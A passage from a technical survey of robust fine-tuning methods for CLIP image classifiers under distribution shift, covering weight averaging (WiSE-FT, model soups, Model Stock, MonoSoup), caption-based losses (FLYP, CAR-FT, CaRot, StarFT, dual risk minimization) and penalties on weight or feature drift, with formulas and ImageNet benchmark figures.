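The rule beats full fine-tuning on shifted data in every case here. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use ImageNet's test images, whereas a practitioner would have to hold back some training images.

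The best α ranges from 0.20 to 0.90, so 0.5 is not best in every case. One likely reason is that fine-tuning moves the weights by different distances, and the same α produces a smaller change when the distance is short. The largest values worked best for ALIGN and ViT-H/14, whose highest learning rate was a sixth of CLIP's. With one labelled image per class, small values of α worked best, and larger values became better as the number of images grew.

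### Why averaging might work

The simplest explanation is that the two models make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues measured how often exactly one of them was right, and did the same for two final layers trained on different halves of ImageNet. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models differed more than the two final layers did, on both ImageNet and the shifted sets.

Averaging two models that make different mistakes helps only if the average tends to favor the better answer. The evidence that it does comes from models in which only the final layer was fine-tuned, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores. The zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data, and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet. For example, if the zero-shot model gives a drawing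 of a lemon 5 points for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model gives 2 and 3, the averages are 3.5 and 2.5. The zero-shot model is more confident, so the averaged model gives its answer, "lemon".

Roughly the same thing happened with real images. When the two models disagreed, the average matched the zero-shot model's prediction more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. On ImageNet itself, it matched the fine-tuned model's prediction more often.

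Averaging the outputs of two models can help even when the models have no common origin. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two EfficientNets that other researchers had trained separately. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose by 13.6 and 6.9 points over the EfficientNets alone, with no loss on ImageNet.

None of this explains why averaging the weights of every layer works. For that, the usual idea is *linear mode connectivity*, which means that the straight line between two sets of weights stays in a region of low error. Neyshabur and colleagues had found this for two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. WiSE-FT follows the line from the pretrained model itself to a fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues state the condition as

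Acc(θ(α)) ≥ (1 − α) · Acc(θ₀) + α · Acc(θ₁),

and found that it held for every α they tried, on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. The right-hand side is the accuracy we would get by choosing one of the two models at random for each picture. At α = 0.5 this would be 81.4% on ImageNet, and the averaged model scored 86.8%.

But linear mode connectivity describes the result more than it explains it. It doesn't account for why the middle of the line is better than both ends, or why the best point for ImageNet is so close to the best point for sketches. Wortsman and colleagues leave the shape of this region, and the connection between errors on reference and shifted data, as open problems.

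Later attempts have made limited progress. One popular theory is that models generalise better when they lie in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, tested this on averaged CLIP models and found that overall flatness did not reliably predict their accuracy on shifted data. The flatness of certain individual layers, which the paper calls stragglers, predicted it better.

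### Model soups

Researchers normally fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and throw the others away. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, average them instead. A *uniform soup* is the plain average of all the fine-tuned models. A *greedy soup* is more selective:

1. Set aside some labelled pictures (about 2% of ImageNet's training set) and rank the models by their accuracy on them.
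2. Start with the best model.
3. Add the next model to the average. If accuracy on the held-out pictures does not fall, keep it in, and otherwise take it out again.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

Model soups differ from WiSE-FT mainly in that they do not include the zero-shot model. The table shows results for 72 fine-tuned versions of the small CLIP ViT-B/32, and the greedy soup used five of them. The ensembles average the models' outputs.

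| | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The greedy soup beat the best single model by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the shifted sets. The second row shows the tuning problem again, since the two best models were half a point apart on ImageNet but four points apart on shifted data.

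The gains were smaller with a stronger starting model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 58 versions of ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup combined 14 of them and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, the highest published result at the time, and 85.02% on the shifted sets. The single model with the best held-out accuracy scored 90.72% and 84.38%. The differences are statistically significant except on ObjectNet.

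Averaging can also lower accuracy, as it did when a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ moved models so far from their starting point that a region of high error could lie between them. The greedy procedure usually rejects such models, but the uniform soup includes them. Soups also improved less on ImageNet when the models were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, and, unlike ensembles, they did not make the predicted probabilities more reliable.

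Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup of two models should do as well as an ensemble of the same two. For the loss they derive the approximation

*L*(soup) − *L*(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α) · (−*L*″ + β² · *V*).

*L*″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between the models. Where the loss is shaped like a bowl, *L*″ is positive and lowers the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. *V* measures how much the difference between the two models' scores varies across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability, averaged over images. The constant β rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy. *V* is never negative, so its term can only raise the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. *V* is small if the two models are alike or if the soup's predictions are very confident. The approximation agreed well with measured differences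 when the researchers excluded the highest learning rate.

### Soups from two models

Fine-tuning a model 72 times takes a lot of compute. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) get a similar effect from two fine-tuned models and the pretrained one. They first fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 fifty times, changing only the random seed. All fifty models were almost exactly the same distance from their average, 13.13 with a spread of 0.004, as if they lay on a thin shell around it. Averaging several of them gives a point closer to the centre, and accuracy rose as more models were averaged, from 79.7% for a single model to 80.6% for all fifty.

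The geometry then gives a shortcut to the centre. Measure all weights from the pretrained model, so that it sits at zero, and write the two fine-tuned models as μ + *e*₁ and μ + *e*₂, where μ is the centre. The measurements suggest that *e*₁, *e*₂ and μ are all at right angles to one another and that *e*₁ and *e*₂ have the same length *r*. The cosine of the angle θ between the two fine-tuned models is then

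cos θ = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + *r*²).

Their midpoint is closer to the centre than either of them, but it still overshoots. The closest point to μ on the line from the pretrained model to the midpoint lies at a fraction

*t* = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + *r*²/2) = 2 cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

of the way along. At an angle of 60° this is two thirds, so a third of the weight goes back to the pretrained model. The less the two fine-tuned models agree, the larger that share becomes. Each layer has its own angle and so its own *t*, and the formula needs no validation data. In the full method, the two models are merged in this way after every epoch and training continues from the result.

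On ViT-B/32, Model Stock scored 79.9% on ImageNet and 51.0% on the shifted sets. A greedy soup of 48 models scored 80.4% and 50.8%, and ordinary fine-tuning scored 78.4% and 47.0%. On the larger ViT-L/14, Model Stock raised ImageNet accuracy from 87.1% to 87.7% and shifted accuracy from 68.0% to 73.5%. With stronger data augmentation, Model Stock on ViT-B/32 reached 81.2% on ImageNet but only 48.7% on the shifted sets, about 2 points below the comparable greedy soup.

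Jang and colleagues think that closeness to the centre also explains WiSE-FT, because the line from the pretrained to the fine-tuned model passes nearer to the centre than the fine-tuned model does. Their own figures support this for ImageNet but not for the shifted sets. These come from merging models only once, after training:

| | Distance from the centre | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
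|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two models | 9.19 | 80.2% | 47.8% |
| The same two, merged with the pretrained model | 7.62 | 80.3% | 50.4% |
| Four models, merged with the pretrained model | 5.16 | 80.5% | 49.8% |
| Average of all fifty models | about 0 | 80.6% | 48.9% |

ImageNet accuracy rises steadily towards the centre. But accuracy under distribution shift is highest for the two models merged with the pretrained one, which are well away from the centre, and falls as the merged model gets closer to it. The pretrained weights therefore seem to contribute something that averaging fine-tuned models can't, which fits the idea that fine-tuning loses abilities the zero-shot model had.

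### A different coefficient for each picture or each part of the update

WiSE-FT uses one α for every picture. If the zero-shot model is better on drawings and the fine-tuned one on photographs, it would make sense to vary it. *DaWin* (2024) does this with the entropy of each model's predictions, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one class. In its simplest form, the coefficient for a picture is

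α(*x*) = exp(−*H*₁) / (exp(−*H*₀) + exp(−*H*₁)),

where *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the entropies of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. With entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, α is about 0.27, so the picture gets a model closer to the more confident zero-shot one. This puts into practice the finding that each model is more confident where it is better.

Merging the weights separately for every picture would be slow, so *DaWin* sorts a batch of test pictures into a few groups with similar coefficients and merges the weights once per group. It needs no extra training. But each picture has to go through both original models before the merged one can classify it, so the method loses one of the main advantages of WiSE-FT, which adds no computation when the model is in use.

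Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, object to the single coefficient for another reason, which is that it shrinks every part of the fine-tuning update equally, although some parts may matter more than others. To see what makes merging succeed, they first applied the Model Stock formula to all 2,415 pairs among 70 of the fine-tuned models from the soups experiment. Many merged models did worse than the better model in their pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Merging tended to help when the two updates pointed in similar directions.

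This seems to contradict *Model soups*, where averaging two models helped more when their updates were closer to a right angle, but the two studies measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues compared the merged model's accuracy with the average accuracy of the pair, which is easier to beat than the accuracy of the better model. The Model Stock formula also gives weights close to the pretrained ones when the updates are at right angles, which greatly lowers accuracy on ImageNet. In support of their view, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues built a greedy soup that chose its ingredients by similarity of direction instead of held-out accuracy, and it did about as well as the original.

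Their own method, MonoSoup, needs only one fine-tuned model and the pretrained weights. For each layer it takes the matrix of changes that fine-tuning made and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate directions of change, each with a size σ. A few large directions usually account for most of the change. To decide how many count as large, the method turns the sizes into proportions *p*ᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ and computes

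*k* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

rounded to a whole number. Four directions of equal size give *k* = 4, while one very large direction and three tiny ones give a value close to 1. MonoSoup then scales the *k* largest directions and the remaining ones by two different amounts, which it calculates from how quickly the sizes fall off and how much of the total change the small directions carry.

Deleting the small directions lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even when the remaining directions made up 95% of the change as measured by the sum of squared sizes. Earlier work on merging models for simpler tasks had found that these directions, which look like noise, could be deleted. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that rescaling the small directions instead improved average shifted accuracy by about 1% over the strongest baseline, and by up to 8% for fine-tuned models that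 were initially weak on shifted data, while ImageNet accuracy stayed high. MonoSoup also works with WiSE-FT. Averaging its edited model with the zero-shot model gave a better combination of ImageNet and shifted accuracy than averaging the original fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model.

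## Fine-tuning with the captions as well as the images

Full fine-tuning usually leaves CLIP's text encoder untrained. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLYP, which trains both encoders by continuing CLIP's original contrastive training with captions made from the labels. Later methods add terms to the training loss that keep some of the model's responses to text or images close to their original values.

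### The contrastive loss

One training step of FLYP on ImageNet runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 512 labelled pictures.
2. Turn each label into a caption by putting the class name into a randomly chosen template, such as "a photo of a lemon".
3. Compute the contrastive loss on these pairs, as in CLIP's pretraining, and adjust both encoders to reduce it.

Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, divided by a constant that CLIP learns during training. The loss is

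Σᵢ [ −ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ) − ln( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ) ) ].

The left-hand term is small when a picture matches its own caption better than it matches the others in the batch, and the right-hand term is small when a caption matches its own picture better than it matches the others. After training, the model classifies images the same way a zero-shot model does, but with the fine-tuned encoders.

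Ordinary fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which resembles the left-hand term but compares each picture with a fixed list of classes.

| | Cross-entropy on a final layer | FLYP |
|---|---|---|
| Each picture is compared with | All 1,000 classes | The 512 captions in the batch |
| Each caption is compared with | Nothing | The 512 pictures in the batch |
| Source of the class vectors | A matrix *W*, whose numbers training changes directly | The text encoder, run again at every step |
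| Weights that change | Image encoder and *W* | Image encoder and text encoder |

A random batch of 512 images contains only about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so FLYP compares each image with fewer than half of the incorrect classes at each step. However, all the class vectors come from one text encoder, so a step that improves the vector for "lemon" can also move the vector for "orange".

### When two pictures share a class

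In a batch of this size, about 40% of the pictures share their class with at least one other picture. The loss then treats a correct caption as a wrong one. Suppose that two pictures both show lemons and both have the caption "a photo of a lemon". If *s* is the similarity of one of them to that caption and *R* is the sum of the exponentials for all the other captions, its left-hand term is

−ln( e^*s* / (2e^*s* + *R*) ) = ln 2 − ln( 2e^*s* / (2e^*s* + *R*) ).

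The constant ln 2 has no effect on training, and the rest of the loss still falls as the picture matches "lemon" more closely than it matches other captions. In the right-hand term, each of the two identical captions is compared with both pictures, and their combined loss is lowest when both pictures match equally well. Identical captions therefore do little harm. If one caption came from a different template, such as "a drawing of a lemon", training would push each picture away from a description of its own class.

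Goyal and colleagues removed these terms on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with only two classes, where about half the captions in a batch belong to the same class as each image. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, even where the match seems wasteful. But their PatchCamelyon experiments used a single caption template, so all the clashes were between identical captions. Accuracy may have fallen simply because removing the terms took away a useful pull towards equal similarity.

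### Results on ImageNet and with few labels

The main experiments used CLIP ViT-B/16 and averaged results over five runs. Full fine-tuning started with the final layer built from the class names. Weight averaging used the mixing coefficient with the highest ImageNet validation accuracy. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy, then average accuracy over the five shifted sets.

| | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
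|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% / 58.7% | |
| Linear probe | 79.9% / 57.2% | 80.0% / 58.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% / 54.8% | 82.5% / 61.3% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% / 60.5% | 82.1% / 61.8% |
| FLYP | 82.6% / 60.2% | 82.9% / 63.2% |

FLYP was the most accurate method on ImageNet, both with and without averaging. On the shifted sets without averaging, it beat full fine-tuning by 5.4 points but was slightly less accurate than LP-FT. With averaging, FLYP was the most accurate on the shifted sets too.

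Without averaging, FLYP also lost some of CLIP's original accuracy. It gained 11.1 points over the zero-shot model on ImageNetV2, 3.3 on ObjectNet and 1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lost 6.3 on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Its mean accuracy on the four sets other than ImageNetV2 was 0.9 points below the zero-shot model's. With averaging, it beat the zero-shot model on every set except ImageNet-R, where it was 1.7 points behind.

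The advantage also held when labels were scarce. With averaging, FLYP beat LP-FT on the shifted sets by 1.5 points after training on four ImageNet images per class, and by 0.8 points after 16. The differences were larger on two-class problems, which were tested only for reference accuracy. On PatchCamelyon with 16 examples per class, FLYP scored 74.5%, full fine-tuning 71.6% and LP-FT 69.8%. On Rendered SST2, where the model judges whether a sentence shown as an image is positive or negative, FLYP scored 68.0% and LP-FT 63.6% with 32 examples per class.

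### Why the contrastive loss might help

Goyal and colleagues suggest that FLYP works because it uses the same loss CLIP was pretrained with. They support this by testing other explanations, mostly on ImageNet and iWildCam. iWildCam is a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps, and its shifted images come from cameras in other places. Its results are reported as F1 scores that give every species equal weight.

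- *Updating the text encoder.* Training both encoders with cross-entropy did much worse than FLYP on ImageNet. On iWildCam it lost 2 points on reference data and 0.6 on shifted data.
- *The contrastive loss alone.* Freezing the text encoder lowered the iWildCam scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points, and also hurt results on ImageNet.
- *Varied captions.* Using one template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet before averaging.
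- *Using both losses.* Adding cross-entropy with equal weight lowered the iWildCam scores from 53.0 to 50.4 on reference data and from 38.1 to 37.6 on shifted data.

These experiments show that FLYP needs both the contrastive loss and a trainable text encoder, but not that it works because it matches pretraining. A contrastive loss might also suit models pretrained in other ways. The match is also only partial, since CLIP's original batches were 64 times larger and had varied captions from the web. A more direct test would take several models pretrained with different losses and fine-tune each model with each of those losses. If Goyal and colleagues are right, each model should do best with the loss used to pretrain it.

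### CAR-FT and the context of a picture

CLIP can recognise the style and setting of a picture as well as the object in it. *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this ability survives fine-tuning, using PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. CLIP named the right style 82.5% of the time before fine-tuning on the object labels and 26.7% afterwards, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among the four styles.

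Their method, CAR-FT, tries to preserve this ability. CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for every combination of template and class name. Averaging over the templates gives the usual final layer, with one column per class. Averaging over the class names gives a context layer, with one column per template, so that it scores a picture for "a sketch of a", "a blurry photo of a" and so on. The context layer stays fixed during training. If *p* is the set of context probabilities from the original image encoder and *q* the set from the encoder in training, the loss is

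cross-entropy + α · Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), with α = 1.

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. For example, suppose the original model assigns a picture an 80% probability of being a sketch and a 20% probability of being a photograph. If fine-tuning changes these to 70% and 30%, the penalty is about 0.03. If it changes them to 20% and 80%, the penalty is about 0.83.

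CAR-FT needs a set of templates that describe contexts, in addition to the labels. With CLIP ViT-B/16, it scored 83.3% on ImageNet and averaged 56.9% on the five shifted sets. Ordinary fine-tuning from the same starting layer scored 81.2% on ImageNet and averaged 48.7% on the shifted sets. These averages are not comparable with FLYP's because the zero-shot model scored only 29.8% on ObjectNet in the CAR-FT experiments, against 55.4% in the FLYP experiments. On the other four sets, CAR-FT averaged 63.0% and the zero-shot model averaged 59.5%.

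The fine-tuned model's accuracy at naming styles in PACS also rose to 83.5%, so the penalty works as designed. It is less clear whether this awareness of context improves accuracy under shift, because the penalty also keeps the image features in general close to their original values, and Mao and colleagues did not test meaningless templates for comparison.

### CaRot and calibrated predictions

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned models made many confident mistakes on the five shifted sets. Their calibration error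 averaged 21.9 points after full fine-tuning and 18.4 after FLYP, compared with 7.4 for zero-shot CLIP.

Their method, CaRot, adds two terms to FLYP's loss:

contrastive loss + 0.2 · ‖*V*ᵀ*V* − *I*‖² + 1.5 · (KL divergence from the teacher).

*V* is the last matrix of the image encoder, and *I* is the identity matrix. The middle term discourages features that nearly repeat one another, and is zero when the columns of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1. The *teacher* is an exponential moving average of the model's own weights, starting from zero-shot CLIP. The last term compares the teacher's probabilities with the model's over all images and captions in the batch. This term discourages overconfidence because the teacher changes slowly and its probabilities are less extreme than the labels. CaRot needs no text beyond the class names and usual templates, but it needs a second copy of both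 encoders during training.

The design comes from a theorem in which one quantity limits both accuracy and calibration on shifted data. Apart from terms that training can't control, that quantity is

calibration error on reference data + *d* / σ,

where *d* is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some features are redundant. The theorem assumes that each feature, taken alone, has the same distribution in the reference and shifted data. That is hard to believe when photographs give way to sketches.

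CaRot scored 83.1% on ImageNet and averaged 62.6% on the five shifted sets, compared with 81.5% and 57.5% for full fine-tuning. Its calibration error under shift was 7.9 points, close to the zero-shot model's. With the teacher but without the penalty on redundant features, it scored 83.0% and 62.3%, so nearly all of the improvement over FLYP came from the teacher.

In the same experiments, replacing cross-entropy with FLYP's contrastive loss raised accuracy under distribution shift by 1.9 points, less than the 3.2 points gained by keeping cross-entropy and adding the teacher.

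### StarFT and spurious features

A feature is *spurious* if it often appears with a class in the training images but isn't part of what defines it, such as snow in pictures of huskies. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025, not the Kim and colleagues cited earlier) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, where land birds and water birds appear against backgrounds of land or water. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 25.9% for zero-shot CLIP and 21.5% after FLYP on ImageNet, which suggests that fine-tuning made the model rely more on backgrounds.

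StarFT tries to prevent this by telling the model in words what it should not learn. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists kinds of feature that might mislead an image classifier, such as background, texture and resolution, and then writes specific phrases for each. The main experiments used backgrounds only. At each training step, the method attaches random phrases to the class captions, giving for example "a photo of a husky on the beach". It then compares how the original and fine-tuned models match the pictures to these captions:

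contrastive loss + λ · (KL divergence between the two models' probabilities), with λ starting at 0.5 and shrinking during training.

The comparison leaves out captions of the picture's own class, because a poor zero-shot model would otherwise make it harder to learn the right answer. According to Kim and colleagues, CaRot has this weakness because its teacher starts from the zero-shot model. On iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP scores only 8.7% on the reference data, they measured 40.6% for CaRot, 48.5% for FLYP and 50.1% for StarFT.

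StarFT scored 82.9% on ImageNet and averaged 64.4% on four shifted sets, excluding ObjectNet, compared with 82.6% and 60.6% for FLYP. StarFT's worst-group score on Waterbirds rose to 40.2%, well above the zero-shot model's. This is surprising because the penalty only trains the model to keep its original response to backgrounds, including any existing bias.

An ablation on ImageNet shows how much the wording matters. These runs did not shrink λ or exclude the picture's own class.

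| Text added to the class captions in the penalty | ImageNet | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (FLYP) | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| No added text | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Random words | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| Spurious descriptions | 82.7% | 64.2% |

Random words gave 3.2 of the 3.6 points gained on the shifted sets, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the model's responses to text near their original values, whatever the text describes. Waterbirds tests reliance on backgrounds more directly, but the paper reports no random-word result for it.

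### Dual risk minimization and core features

The opposite approach is to describe what the model *should* use. *Dual Risk Minimization* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) separates core features, which define a class, from other features that may still help. A snowy slope is useful evidence of skis when the skis are hard to see, but misleading when the picture clearly shows something else.

They want a model that does well on the reference data while keeping its error in the worst possible setting below some limit. Nobody can measure error in every setting, so they replace it with a penalty for ignoring core features:

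*R*(ordinary captions, true labels) + λ · *R*(descriptions, soft labels).

Each *R* is an average loss over the training pictures. GPT-4 writes the descriptions, prompted to list the visible features of each class without its surroundings. For a cougar, it gave "a large, tawny cat with a muscular build and a small head". In one example, changing the background of a picture of a balance beam cut the picture's similarity to an ordinary caption by 29%, but its similarity to the description by only 2%. Replacing the beam raised the similarity to the caption by 8% and cut the similarity to the description by 57%.

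A *soft label* spreads probability over several classes. The method uses the original CLIP to score how well each training picture matches the description of its class, then rescales the scores within each class so that the best match gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The rescaled score becomes the probability of the true class, and the other classes share the rest in proportion to how well their descriptions match the picture. If a cougar picture gets 0.7, the other classes share 0.3. The worst-matching cougar picture has a soft label that gives "cougar" zero probability, so the model learns that picture's true class only from the ordinary loss.

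The finished model makes one prediction from the ordinary captions and another from the descriptions, and combines them. With CLIP ViT-B/16, it scored 82.0% on ImageNet, 0.6 points lower than FLYP, and averaged 63.2% on the five shifted sets, 3.0 points higher than FLYP.

The content of the text seems to matter more here than in StarFT. On iWildCam, with a larger CLIP model, replacing the descriptions with ordinary captions lowered scores from 61.8 to 54.4 on reference data and from 49.2 to 45.1 on shifted data. But the model trained with descriptions also scored 45.1 on shifted data when it used only ordinary captions at test time. The descriptions therefore helped under shift mainly by giving the trained model another set of captions to use.

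### Outside text and extra computation

CAR-FT, StarFT and dual risk minimization need text that does not come with a labelled dataset, so someone has to write or generate it. Descriptions generated by a language model may be wrong. All these methods require more computation per training step than ordinary fine-tuning.

The teams say the text need not be elaborate. Mao and colleagues got the same accuracy under distribution shift from seven well-chosen templates as from 80, though accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1 points lower. Kim and colleagues used one list of phrases for every dataset, and replacing GPT-3.5 with an open model, Llama 3.3, changed average accuracy under shift by only 0.1 points. They argue that a wrong phrase does limited damage because the model can still learn from everything else. On iWildCam, dual risk minimization scored 39.2 under shift with descriptions from a Llama 3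 model with 8 billion parameters and 40.0 with descriptions from GPT-4, while FLYP scored 35.6. Mao and colleagues accept that their method may not work for models pretrained on images alone or for tasks without suitable templates.

Li, Xie and colleagues report that training and using their model takes about 20% more computation than FLYP, which they consider a small increase for the gain. Mao and colleagues say CAR-FT adds no extra training computation. This is fair compared with LP-FT, which has an additional training stage, but CAR-FT still runs each image through the original image encoder as well as the one being fine-tuned.

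Weight averaging is an alternative that needs fewer resources and no new text. FLYP with averaging matches dual risk minimization without averaging on the shifted sets and beats it by 0.9 points on ImageNet. When both use averaging, dual risk minimization leads by 0.8 points on the shifted sets and trails by 0.5 on ImageNet. StarFT keeps more of its advantage over FLYP when both use averaging, leading by 1.9 points on the four shifted sets in its own paper's tests, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

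## Penalising change to the model, and how far recent methods differ

Most of the caption-based methods add a term that keeps a model's responses close to their original values. A more direct approach, which needs no text, penalises change in the model's weights or in the features it computes. On ImageNet, simple penalties of this kind do about as well as the most elaborate recent methods.

Several papers that test these methods leave out ObjectNet, so the fairest common measure is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A (the *four-set average*).

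### Limits on the weights

L2-SP, which Li, Grandvalet and Davoine introduced in 2018, is the simplest penalty on the weights. Kira (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Robustness when Finetuning Foundation Models*, writes its loss as

task loss + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, θ for the current ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is λ(θ − θ₀), so each training step pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value, and pulls harder the further the weight has moved. Ordinary weight decay has the same form but pulls the weights towards zero.

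L2-SP uses one λ for the whole network, although some layers may need to change more than others. Tian, Kira and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with TPGM (trainable projected gradient method), which gives each layer its own limit γ on its distance from the pretrained weights. Training takes an ordinary step, which brings a layer to some new weights θ̃. If these are further from θ₀ than γ, the method moves them back to the limit:

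θ = θ₀ + (γ / ‖θ̃ − θ₀‖) · (θ̃ − θ₀).

For example, a layer that has moved a distance of 5 under a limit of 3 keeps 60% of its movement. This equals averaging the layer with its pretrained version at a mixing coefficient of 0.6, so TPGM resembles WiSE-FT applied during training, with a separate coefficient for each layer. There are too many limits to choose by hand, so TPGM learns them with an outer optimisation that adjusts the limits while an inner one trains the weights.

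Tian, Huang and Kira later observed that the limits mostly had an effect when they shrank, because a growing limit often leaves the weights free to move. Their next method, SPD (selective projection decay), has no stored limits. At each step it checks whether a layer's gradient step goes against the direction in which the layer has moved so far, and pulls the layer back only if it does. If the layer's distance from θ₀ has just grown from *d*₁ to *d*₂, the correction is

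θ ← θ − λ · ((*d*₂ − *d*₁) / *d*₂) · (θ − θ₀).

If a step increases a layer's distance from the pretrained weights from 4 to 5, setting λ = 1 returns the distance to 4. A larger λ can bring the layer closer to those weights than it was before the step.

Chopra and colleagues tested TPGM and SPD on CLIP ViT-B/16. The four-set averages in this table are calculated from their scores on each set.

| | ImageNet | Four-set average |
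|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| SPD | 82.4% | 60.7% |
| TPGM | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 61.9% |

TPGM and WiSE-FT both recovered all the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had lost under shift, and both scored higher on ImageNet. They were within a point of each other on both measures, so learning a limit for every layer brought little benefit over a single coefficient applied after training. Wortsman and colleagues had similarly found that plain penalties on the weights did no better than varying the mixing coefficient.

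### How far the features move

The distance between two sets of weights is only a rough guide to how differently the two models behave. A large change in some weights may hardly affect the output, while a small change in others may alter it a lot. A penalty on the features avoids this problem. Each training picture goes through both the original encoder, which stays frozen, and the encoder in training. If these produce the vectors *r*⁰ and *r*, the loss is

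cross-entropy + λ · ‖*r* − *r*⁰‖².

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* first measured how far the features of ViT-B/16 move without such a penalty. The measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the features that two models give to the same pictures. Let *X* and *Y* be the two sets of features, with one row per picture and the average subtracted from each column. Then

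CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of features is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

On ImageNet's test images, the similarity between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' features was only 0.40. WiSE-FT, which averages the two models' weights, raised the similarity to the zero-shot features to 0.83. Averaging their feature vectors instead gave 0.67.

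Rotating the features does not change CKA, but it would disrupt any method that relies on particular directions having particular meanings. The paper therefore also used a sparse autoencoder, the basis of its own method, SAE-FT.

### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that describes each feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. ViT-B/16 turns a picture into a vector of 512 numbers, and the dictionary for it has 2,048 directions. The autoencoder works in two steps:

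*s* = TopK(*W*ₑ*r*) and *r̃* = *W*_d*s*.

The matrix *W*ₑ computes 2,048 activations, and TopK keeps the 16 largest and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder then adds up the columns of *W*_d, which are the dictionary's directions, in proportion to the activations. Training makes the sum *r̃* as close as possible to *r*. Because the autoencoder can use only 16 directions for each picture, many directions come to represent something recognisable. In one example, the zero-shot model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and the dictionary had separate directions for the two.

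An autoencoder trained on the zero-shot model's features gives two more measures of drift. The first is the share of variation in a model's features that the autoencoder's dictionary does not explain. The second is the share of an image's active dictionary directions that stay active after fine-tuning.

| | CKA with zero-shot | Unexplained variation | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
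| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Squared penalty on the features | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% |

A value above 1 in the middle column means the dictionary reconstructs the features less accurately than guessing the average vector for every picture would, so the old dictionary is useless after ordinary fine-tuning.

WiSE-FT also changes the features considerably. It keeps fewer than half of the active directions, but its published accuracy under shift is almost the same as that of the squared penalty, which leaves the features nearly as they were. Keeping drift small is one way to preserve accuracy, but models that drift by different amounts can be similarly accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the paper took WiSE-FT's accuracy from Wortsman and colleagues, whose model may not be the one used to measure drift. Drift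 was also measured only on ImageNet photographs, so the measurements don't show how far the features of sketches moved.

### The two terms of SAE-FT

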